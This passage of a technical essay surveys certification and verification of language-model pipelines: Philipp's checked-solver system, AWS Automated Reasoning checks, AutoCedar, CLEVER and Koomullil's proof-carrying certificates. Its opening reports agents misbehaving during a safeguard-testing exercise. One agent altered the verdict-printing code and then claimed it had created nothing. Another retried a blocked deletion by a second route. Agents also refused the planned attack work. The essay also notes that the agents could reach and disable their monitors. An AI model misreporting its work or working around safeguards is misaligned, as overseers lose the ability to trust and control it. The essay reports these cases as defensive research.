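Philipp then tested the safeguards directly by inserting known defects and recording which ones got through. The original plan was for AI agents to invent attacks and try to deceive the system, but the agents' own safety training made them refuse or stop. One of them had already changed the code that prints the verdict, although its final report stated that it had created nothing. Philipp switched to a fixed list of defects, and included that change:

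| Type of defect | Inserted | Accepted at first | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False SAT certificate | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Wrong translation from AIR | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Change to the printed verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers and the validator stopped everything aimed at them. The defects that got through exposed six gaps, by Philipp's count, in the ordinary programs and rules that supervise the agents. Five of the gaps involve the defects in the last four rows of the table, including two in the search for hidden gaps in proofs. The sixth was that no rule required running the validator. The agents had run it on most of the crates because they were instructed to, but not on the SMT checker. The system now rejects any change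 to a checker unless every query has passed both certification and validation.

The zeros in the last column show only that the fixes stop the defects they were written for. An outside reviewer supplied two of the three changes to the printed verdict after a first fix, which had failed to stop them. Philipp also warns that the supervising programs run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. The programs have not yet been moved out of the agents' reach.

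Even an agent with no bad intentions can try to get around these limits. While cleaning up after the experiment, the coordinating agent tried to delete some leftover work. When a safeguard blocked the deletion, the agent tried another way, and a separate permission system stopped the second attempt.

### What remains trusted

The specifications are the most important remaining assumption. They come to about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and another 2,500 lines of Verus copies, which a person can realistically read, compared with the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote in total. A specification can be correct but require too little. The one for SAT certificates requires the checker to be sound but doesn't require it to be complete. A checker that deliberately rejected some valid certificates would still satisfy the theorem, and only a reviewer could notice the missing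 requirement.

The rest of the trusted base includes Isabelle's kernel and code generator, the compilers, the grounding step for answer-set programs, and several parsers. Most of the parsers have a second version for comparison or a proof of their own. The parsers, the surrounding code and the code that prints verdicts total up to 8,500 lines, which no person has reviewed. The supervising programs add about 1,400 lines. The theorems about the validator and the SMT checkers are also connected only by an informal argument, because nobody has combined them in Isabelle.

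The system also trusts Verus's front end, which translates Rust into AIR. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version used, each of which lets Verus accept a false statement about an ordinary program. Certificates do not catch these bugs, because the query that the front end produces really has no solution. Philipp argues that the system's own results are safe, because the checkers do not use the affected features and every certificate for a Verus query must also pass a checker that does not depend on Verus. A company that verified its payroll server with Verus would not have that independent check. Certificates would cover its queries, but it would rely on the front end alone to translate its Rust code into AIR correctly.

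Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the few others were also Claude models. Philipp calls a review independent when the reviewing agent worked in a separate session without seeing the other agent's output. The agents may still share blind spots, which matters less for proofs because Isabelle and Verus check them by different methods. Specifications and unverified parsers have no such protection against misunderstandings, and Philipp suggests having a model from another developer write or review one of each pair.

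## What other existing systems cover

Philipp's system concentrates on solvers' answers and the programs that check them. Most other systems that connect language models to solvers concentrate on the translation from ordinary language instead, and accept the solver's answer without a certificate. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. Does anyone or anything check the specification against the words?
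2. Has anyone verified the encoding?
3. Does the solver's answer come with a certificate?
4. Has anyone verified the program that checks the certificate?
5. Does the proof apply to the system that actually runs?

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. It became generally available in August 2025. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the service's two stages.

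The first stage turns the rules into a formal policy. The service splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each passage into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, the solvers' input language. A program then combines the results and merges variables that have similar descriptions. The policy's owner can read the rules as English sentences built from fixed templates. No model writes these sentences, so they match the formal rules, including any mistakes in them.

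A solver also generates situations that the rules allow, and the owner marks each one as possible or impossible. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends starting with this test unless the owner is an expert in logic. If the payroll policy lacked clause 3, one such situation would be access for operations alone, and an administrator who saw it would probably notice the problem. The test can reveal the omission only if the solver generates that situation, but it can do so even when every translation omits the clause and comparing translations would find no disagreement.

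AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes another aid, the *fidelity report*, which lists the statements in the source document next to the rules based on them. If the model had skipped the sentence about contractors, the report should show that sentence without a rule.

The second stage checks the chatbot's answers. An and colleagues use a park's admission rules as an example. Admission costs $50, or $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but this reduces the discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends. A senior with $35.40 asks about a low-season visit, and the chatbot says the money is not enough.

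The chatbot's answer is wrong because the senior can use credits. Without them, the senior pays $32.50 plus tax, or $35.75, which is more than the senior has. With credits, the price before tax rises to about $38.13, but the senior can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. The total including tax is then $35.34, six cents less than the senior has. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer, while the solver found the counterexample.

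The service translates the conversation into premises P (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a claim C (no entry). Given the policy M, the claim is *valid* if M ∧ P ⊨ C, *invalid* if M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C, and *satisfiable* if neither holds. The claim in the park example is satisfiable because entry depends on whether the visitor uses credits.

The service has three models translate each conversation separately and uses a solver to compare the results. By default, all three must agree. If they don't, the service returns two of the translations and a situation in which they differ. This rule is stricter than the majority vote that Acar and Goldweber, also writing for Amazon, found unsafe in a quarter of their cases, but both methods can fail because the models may share a misreading.

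A "valid" verdict also covers only what the policy's variables can express. AWS warns that the service might accept the claim "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" if no variable records whether a note is fake. If the payroll policy gives operations access and has no variable for contractors, the service could likewise confirm that a contractor in operations may open the records. It would probably list "contractor" as untranslated, but someone would have to check that list to notice the omission.

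### What the 99% measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" at the launch and repeated the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), but did not explain either time how it was measured. The figure probably comes from a quantity that An and colleagues call soundness. They define it as 1 minus the share of *all* decisions that are wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%.

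Their test had 1,131 answers that the service should approve and 558 that it should not. They also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, without a solver:

| Method | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | "Soundness" | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% |
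| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% |

At its default setting, the service approved only 15% of the right answers, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4%. The language model with extended thinking approved almost four times as many right answers, and its approvals were nearly as reliable. A bank or hospital might prefer the service if a wrong approval would do serious harm and staff can handle the answers it does not approve. But a customer who reads "99% accuracy" probably would not expect these results.

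A "valid" verdict means that no counterexample exists, so checking it easily would require a derivation. The AWS service instead returns the policy rules that support the verdict and an example situation in which the claim is true. AWS's documentation calls these rules "mathematically verifiable proof of validity", but they are not a certificate that a simple checker could confirm. An auditor could check the verdict by giving the rules to another solver.

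The owner attaches a fixed version of the policy to the chatbot's filter, so later edits can't change it unnoticed. The company's own application receives the verdict and must decide whether to show, rewrite or block the answer.

Two further papers with authors from Amazon extend this approach. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic and checks it, instead of checking only the final answer. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to do the translation, since users have to wait for it. The small model took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 17 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only 44% of its first translations on a standard set of logic exercises were equivalent to the reference. For 45% of the exercises, none of its ten attempts was equivalent.

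### Access policies in Cedar

AutoCedar, the system from the first section that turns access rules into Cedar policies, separates the requirements from the policy more strictly. Before a model writes the policy, a program uses the reviewed pieces of the specification to calculate *floors*, the requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, the limits on what it may allow.

For payroll, a floor might require the policy to let finance employees who are not contractors open the records, and a ceiling might forbid access to all contractors. Cedar's symbolic compiler checks the policy against both for every possible request. If the policy admitted everyone in operations, the compiler would return a counterexample, such as a contractor opening the records, and the model would have to tighten the policy because it cannot change the floor or the ceiling.

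An approved *intent map* records how the sentences combine. In the album example, "The producer may also download any track" leads to different floors depending on whether it gives the producer a separate right to download or allows only a band member who is also the producer to download.

The target covers only the actions named in the requirements. If the payroll rules cover opening records but not exporting them, a policy that lets everyone export records would pass.

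Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar's policies with independent reference policies in 200 cases. The policies were equivalent in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar returns only policies that pass the check against their target, so a difference from the reference suggests that the target was wrong or left something unspecified.

Another test of AutoCedar used 316 access requests based on real requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's data models could express 270 of them, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. With direct generation, the figures were 253 and 109. Almost all of AutoCedar's failures came from a concept missing from the data model.

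Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, argue that this kind of synthesis faces a paradox. If the administrator's description is complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can compile it without a language model, but if it is ambiguous, there is nothing definite to verify the model's reading against. The argument seems too strong, because people can often recognise a correct statement that they could not have written, an ability that AutoCedar's review relies on.

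PolicySummarizer describes which requests an existing cloud policy allows. It derives an exact pattern from the policy, has a language model simplify the pattern, and measures how closely the two agree. If they differ too much, the user gets the exact pattern. In a user study, the tool raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. An administrator could use such a description to notice that a policy gives contractors access, regardless of who wrote it. The simplified pattern may still be slightly wrong, since the average similarity score was 0.93 out of 1.

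Cedar enforces the same policy text that the compiler analysed, so the policy needs no translation between analysis and enforcement. However, Cedar's developers test the enforcement program instead of proving it correct. Amazon's platform for AI agents, Bedrock AgentCore, applies Cedar policies to the agents' tool calls, and users can also write those policies in ordinary language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar system for another rule language and notes that no such system can make up for a condition missing from the policy, even if it checks every action.

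### Language models that call a solver

A language model can also use a solver to answer a single question. The model writes the question as a program, and the solver works out the answer. The systems Logic-LM and SatLM established this method in 2023. If the program doesn't run, the error message helps the model correct it. But a program that runs may still describe the wrong problem, so researchers now count the two kinds of failure separately, as *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) does.

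In the 2025 conference paper *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling test each constraint on concrete examples. One law school admission test puzzle, about technicians who repair radios, televisions and VCRs, states that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might mistranslate this as the weaker claim that there is *some* type they do not both repair.

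For each constraint, the model also describes one situation that should be allowed and one that should not. Here, it should be impossible for Stacy and Yolanda to both repair televisions. The solver z3 finds a solution that satisfies both this situation and the faulty constraint, which exposes the mistake. The system marks an answer as verified only if every constraint handles both of its situations correctly.

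With GPT-4, the system answered 71% of the law school questions correctly, compared with 43% for Logic-LM and 35% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. It marked 22% of its answers, about 50, as verified. All of these were right after Raza and Milic-Frayling corrected mistakes in the dataset. They confirmed the mistakes against the original exam answers. Four other test sets brought the number of verified answers to about 1,000, again with no errors after corrections. Current models would probably solve many of these puzzles without help, but a reliable signal that an answer is right would still be useful.

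The check can fail when the model makes the same mistake in both the constraint and the example. The weaker GPT-3.5 once translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both, so the two agreed. The examples also test only constraints the model has written, so if a payroll specification lacks clause 3, no example will test that clause.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a way to check a model's formula without relying on a model to review it. A rule-based program derives a second formula from the grammar of each sentence, and z3 tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. The program and the model are unlikely to make the same mistake. However, a grammatical analysis of "contractors must not see payroll" cannot supply the unstated step from contractors to the operations group.

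Neither z3's verdict on a question nor its verdicts during these checks come with a certificate that the systems examine.

Language models can be unreliable judges of translations into formal logic. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) translate statements about what groups of agents can achieve into formulas, then pass these to a model checker, a program that tests them against a description of a system. The best small model they trained scored 0.84 out of 1 when judged by Llama 3.3, an older open language model they chose because it agreed best with human experts. The strongest commercial models were the worst judges because they rejected too many correct paraphrases.

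### Plans and plan validators

For planning problems, a language model can propose a sequence of actions, and a *validator* simulates it. If the plan fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2024 as *LLM-Modulo*, arguing that language models can't plan on their own but can help with planning.

A validator can check a plan without a separate proof, so users have to trust the validator but not the model that wrote the plan. The standard validator, VAL, is unverified, but Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich published one in 2018 that they had proved correct in Isabelle.

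Even a verified validator relies on the formal description of each action. If the description of "add a person to finance" omits the condition that the person is not a contractor, the validator will accept a plan that gives a contractor access to payroll. In some systems, a language model writes these descriptions too and an ordinary planner searches for the plan, so the descriptions can contain translation errors.

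To verify that no plan exists or that a plan is optimal, users need the verified encoder or the pseudo-Boolean certificates described earlier, both of which start from a formal planning task.

### CLEVER

Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, introduced a benchmark that requires a proof about the specification as well as the program. It has 161 small programming problems. For each one, a model receives a description in words and must produce:

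1. a specification in Lean;
2. a proof that this specification is equivalent to a reference that people wrote, which the model could not see when writing its own;
3. a program in Lean;
4. a proof that the program meets the reference.

In 2025, the best systems completed all four steps for one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 59 problems, which now appears to be the highest published score, while GPT-5.4 solved 56 and Kimi K2.5 solved 35. The agents also had better tools than the 2025 systems and more than the original ten minutes per problem.

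Many of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found mistakes in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted all of these findings. Fifteen references used "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". The same mistake in a payroll rule would turn "if someone is a contractor, they have no access" into "everyone is a contractor and has no access". Two problems were infeasible because they depend on unsolved mathematical questions, one of which is the Collatz conjecture. In 13 others, the description had more than one reasonable reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reading used in the reference.

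Proving programs correct would not have exposed all of these mistakes. Claude proved that its programs met 34 of the faulty references.

The equivalence proof has a loophole as well. For specifications P and Q, CLEVER asks for a proof of

∀f. (∀x. P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x. Q(f, x))

which means that a program f meets P on every input x exactly when it meets Q on every input. If no program can meet either specification, both sides are always false and the theorem is true, even if P and Q have nothing to do with each other. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring equivalence for each input separately, or a program that meets each specification.

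They also report a more lenient measure, which accepts any reasonable specification with a program proved to meet it. By this measure, Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems. Claude itself largely judged which specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected its reasoning and found it reliable.

Later results do not replace these scores because each covers only part of the task. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports 62.1% on a version of CLEVER in another programming style, but the specifications were given. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.6 only on writing specifications. With CLEVER's method, 145 of the model's 161 specifications compiled, but compiling does not show that a specification is right. Tests can also mislead. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected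 every wrong one, even though its precondition excluded every input that the program was supposed to handle.

CLEVER measures how often models interpret a description correctly, but it does not give users a way to check a new specification, because its check needs a correct reference to compare against. A company that already had such a reference for its payroll rules would not need a model to write another. However, CLEVER does verify the Lean program that runs, whereas SWE-Proof has to assume that its verified code is equivalent to the Python fix.

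### The systems side by side

In the table, "proved" means a theorem or an accepted certificate covers the step. "Tested" includes review by people or models, and "trusted" means users rely on the step without a check. "Absent" means the system has no such step, for example because the model writes the solver's input directly.

| System | Specification against the words | Encoding | Answer or proof | Checker | Running system |
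|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | Tested | Absent | Trusted | Absent | Trusted |
| AutoCedar | Tested | Proved in Lean, tested in Rust | Trusted | Absent | Tested |
| Raza and Milic-Frayling | Tested | Absent | Trusted | Absent | Absent |
| Language model with plan validator | Trusted | Absent | Proved for plans, absent for "no plan exists" | Proved or trusted, depending on the validator | Trusted |
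| CLEVER | Proved equivalent to a trusted reference | Absent | Proved | Trusted | Proved for the source code, compiler trusted |
| Philipp | Tested | Proved from AIR onwards, Rust front end trusted | Proved | Proved | Compiler trusted |

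## Combining the guarantees of separate stages

Every system in the table combines proved steps with steps that are only tested or trusted, so the guarantee for the whole system is not a theorem. A proof about an encoder covers every input, a test score covers only the cases tested, and a reviewer's approval is one person's opinion of one specification.

What people can prove is a conditional statement: if certain assumptions hold, so does the conclusion. Suppose the payroll company has a correctness theorem for its encoder and certificates for the solver's answers. The conclusion that the running system gives access only in ways the administrator would accept then follows from four assumptions:

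| Assumption | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Contractors belong to operations and to no other group | A daily comparison with the staff directory |
| Given that, the administrator would accept any arrangement that satisfies the three clauses | Review, and the administrator's answers about concrete cases |
| Every server that holds the records enforces the solver's answer | An audit of the servers' settings |
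| The proof assistant's kernel, the compilers and the hardware work correctly | Several kernels, and repeated runs on different machines |

A proof assistant can check the short deduction from these assumptions to the conclusion. The evidence helps people decide whether to believe the assumptions, but it is not part of the deduction.

Finding all the assumptions is the hard part. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes a method for *assurance cases*, the structured arguments that engineers use to justify critical systems. The smaller claims in these arguments often support the larger one without logically implying it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding explicit side claims until the larger claim follows logically. In the payroll case, the first assumption in the table is such a side claim. If nobody can say yet what is missing, engineers add an unsupported claim that reads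 "something missing here" so that the gap stays visible.

### Koomullil's trust boundary

Koomullil's *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* applies a similar idea to software built around language models. A *trust boundary* separates the models' outputs from the calculations that Lean checks, and assumptions about those outputs appear in Lean as named axioms. A certificate is valid only if Lean's kernel accepts it and an axiom audit finds no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones and the assumptions declared in the certificate.

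Koomullil sorts the assumptions into four tiers:

1. Lean's standard axioms.
2. Known mathematical facts that Lean's library does not yet contain in the required form.
3. Cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint.
4. Judgments by language models or people.

Koomullil expects better libraries to turn tiers 2 and 3 into theorems. That is realistic for tier 2 but doubtful for tier 3, because nobody has proved that it is hard to find two different files with the same fingerprint. Writing the fingerprint algorithm in Lean would not prove it.

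Tier 4 will remain, and it contains five assumptions. Four are about language:

- Rewordings labelled as harmless really do keep the meaning, and those labelled as significant change it.
- A model correctly judges whether a document supports or contradicts a claim.
- Splitting an answer into separate claims loses nothing.
- A model's stated confidence in each step of its reasoning is not too high.

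The fifth assumption is that repeated samples from a model are independent and come from the same distribution. For each assumption, Koomullil specifies what evidence a company should keep and how often to renew it. For example, the company should retest the model that judges support and contradiction every month and whenever the model or the documents change.

The audit lists only assumptions that someone has stated as axioms. Of the 46 results Koomullil audited, 17 use no axioms, including those behind the check on agents' actions described earlier. But people wrote the rules that this check enforces, and Koomullil warns that a proof without axioms does not show that those rules are the right ones. The audit also omits the assumption that the payroll clauses capture the administrator's goal, unless someone states it as an axiom.

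### A test on contradictions

One type of certificate covers answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into claims and gives each a weight. Another model judges whether the documents support or contradict each claim. A small program releases the answer only if the supported claims make up enough of the total weight and the contradicted claims make up very little.

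In an invented medical example, the documents support claims that carry 92% of an answer's weight. The drug's label contradicts the remaining claim, that a patient's kidney function is within the drug's approved range, which carries the other 8%. The limit for contradicted claims is 5%, so the program blocks the answer. A Lean proof shows that the program never releases an answer above the limit, but the proof assumes that the model read the label correctly.

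For the test, Koomullil altered claims in answers to questions from HotpotQA, a public dataset, so that they contradicted their sources. A panel of three models confirmed 264 of 300 alterations as contradictions. Another 203 answers were left unaltered:

| Method | Altered answers blocked | Unaltered answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full check, at least 50% of the weight supported | 100% | 6.4% |
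| Full check, at least 90% supported | 100% | 22.7% |
| Looking only for contradictions | 97.7% | 4.4% |

Koomullil originally chose the 90% threshold, and the 6.4% comes from the most favourable threshold tried. At that setting, the full check caught six more contradictions than the simpler method but also blocked four more unaltered answers, so the advantage is small. Koomullil also reworded three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs.

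Another weakness is that GPT-5 judged the contradictions in the check and was also part of the panel that selected the test cases. Contradictions that GPT-5 tends to overlook were therefore less likely to enter the test. Even with a perfect selection, 264 successes would not establish a failure rate below 1%, because a check that misses 1% of contradictions would still catch all 264 about 7% of the time.

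### The stability budget

Koomullil also gives a formula for how large a change in the input, such as a rewording, a pipeline can tolerate. Each stage has a *margin* m and a *gain* g. If the input to a stage changes by less than m, the stage's decision stays the same and its output changes by at most g times as much. The *stability budget* for the whole pipeline is

B = min over i of mᵢ / (g₁ × … × gᵢ₋₁)

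and no input change smaller than B alters the final result.

Suppose the first of two stages has margin 0.3 and gain 2, and the second has margin 0.4. The first stage may double a change before it reaches the second, so the second stage tolerates a change of only 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 in the original input. The budget is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.2, which is 0.2. An input change of 0.15 becomes at most 0.3 at the second stage, which is within its margin. A change of 0.25 is within the first stage's margin but could become 0.5 at the second stage, enough to change its decision.

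A stage that outputs only yes or no has gain zero, because its output is identical as long as its decision doesn't change. Later stages then receive the same input as before, so they don't limit the budget. In Koomullil's seven-stage example, the second stage has gain zero, so the budget depends only on the first two margins, 0.12 and 50, and is 0.12.

The choice of 0.12 as the first stage's margin is questionable. That stage converts text into a list of numbers, and Koomullil sets the margin to the largest change that any listed rewording caused in those numbers. A converter that reacts more strongly to rewording would therefore get a larger margin, which seems backwards. The margin should depend on how close a later decision is to changing. In Koomullil's tests, rewording a short question changed the ten best-matching documents more than 80% of the time.

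Lean has checked the stability theorem only for two stages. The budget formula and the theorem's version for any number of stages have written arguments but no compiled proofs. The *assurance card*, a record meant to accompany each answer and summarise its certificates, exists only as a design.

Stability also says nothing about correctness. A model that leaves out clause 3 however the administrator words the goal is perfectly stable.

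### Adding up the failures

Suppose the pipeline has five stages: writing the specification, encoding it, solving it, checking the certificate and running the result. Each stage fails on at most 1% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, each stage fails on at most 10, so at most 50 requests, or 5%, are affected. The total reaches 5% only if no two stages fail on the same request.

If the company certifies the encoding, the answer and the checker, the other two stages contribute a risk of at most 2%. The company must add the risk that the trusted base is faulty, which is hard to quantify. That risk counts only once, even if all three proofs rely on the same kernel, but one fault in the kernel could invalidate all three.

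Bloomfield and Rushby use the same rule for assurance cases, where the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the claims it follows from. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) adds the risks from two sources of error in a system built on a language model, on the grounds that they are probably not independent in practice. The sum is a valid upper limit, but the real risk may be much lower.

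Multiplying the success rates instead gives 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, which is a failure rate of 4.9%. This is correct if the stages fail independently. The difference from 5% is negligible here, but it grows with the failure rates. If two stages each succeed 90% of the time, multiplication gives 81%. The true figure could be anything from 80%, if their failures never coincide, to 90%, if they always do, and the separate success rates are not enough to determine it.

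In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an exact alternative for AI agents with three layers of safety checks. They multiply the first layer's success rate by the second layer's rate on cases where the first succeeded, and by the third layer's rate on cases where both succeeded. This calculation doesn't assume that the layers succeed or fail independently, but someone has to test them together to measure those rates.

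### Errors that stages have in common

In a chain of stages, shared errors reduce the number of failed requests, because two stages that fail on the same request spoil only one. Shared errors do harm when one check is supposed to catch what another misses. Suppose two reviewing models each approve 1% of faulty specifications. If their mistakes are independent, both approve only one in 10,000. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second reviewer adds nothing, and both approve one in 100.

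In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote missile-defence programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, running 48 programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

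Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures in the million tests from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed less than once.

Using different models only partly prevents shared failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

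*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A model acting as judge also tended to mark another model's wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer itself.

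These results are most relevant to specifications, which are often checked only by having one model review another's work. Philipp's proposal to bring in a model from a second developer should help, but perhaps less as models become more accurate. A different kind of check, such as asking the administrator about a concrete case or translating with a program that follows grammar rules, is less likely to repeat a model's mistake.

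### What an average says about one request

An average failure rate can hide large differences between requests. Suppose 2% of goals depend on an unstated fact, such as which group the contractors belong to, and the model mistranslates half of those goals and no others. The average failure rate is 1%, but an administrator with such a goal has a 50% chance of a mistranslation.

The average can also change. Bensalem and colleagues point out that a company must measure the rates again whenever it replaces the model. They add that the steps of an AI agent depend on one another, so standard statistical methods, which assume independent samples, do not directly apply.

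*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an AI system, reports considerable doubt among practitioners that anyone can calculate a reliable overall probability for a safety case, and uses such numbers mainly for comparison. Comparing the 5% and 2% totals above similarly shows what could be gained from certification, but an administrator should not take either total as reassurance about a particular policy.

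A certificate, by contrast, applies to the particular request, however often the solver is wrong on average.

### The objection from informal intent

A person's intent is not a formal object, so no unconditional proof can run from the administrator's words to the company's servers. Some people object that end-to-end verification is therefore impossible, and they are right if "end-to-end" means such a proof. Neither Philipp nor Koomullil claims to prove that a specification captures what a person meant.

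A conditional guarantee is still useful. It means the payroll company doesn't have to trust the encoder and a solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so people can concentrate on three clauses and a few facts about staff and servers. They can also review the specification once and rely on it for many later answers, each with its own certificate. If a contractor does open a salary record, investigators can look first at the clauses, the staff directory and the servers, because an encoding or solver error is very unlikely.

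Bensalem and colleagues argue that a guarantee about a whole system built on a language model has to be probabilistic, although they prefer yes-or-no guarantees where possible. A conditional guarantee lets the company keep both kinds, because the certified steps have yes-or-no verdicts and any estimated probabilities apply to the named assumptions.

Certification helps little when most of the risk comes from an uncertified stage. If the model writes an unfaithful specification for 30% of goals and the other four stages each fail in 1% of cases, the total failure probability is at most 34%. Certifying three of those four stages lowers this bound only to 31%, plus the risk in the trusted base. Better checks on the specification, such as the entailment graphs described earlier, would help far more.

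The guarantee also depends on someone being able to judge the assumptions. `SignedSupportOracle`, Koomullil's name for one of them, would mean nothing to a payroll administrator, who could however check an assumption like "Contractors belong to no other group" in a few minutes. The company should show its assumptions in ordinary words next to the verdict and name the person responsible for checking each one.
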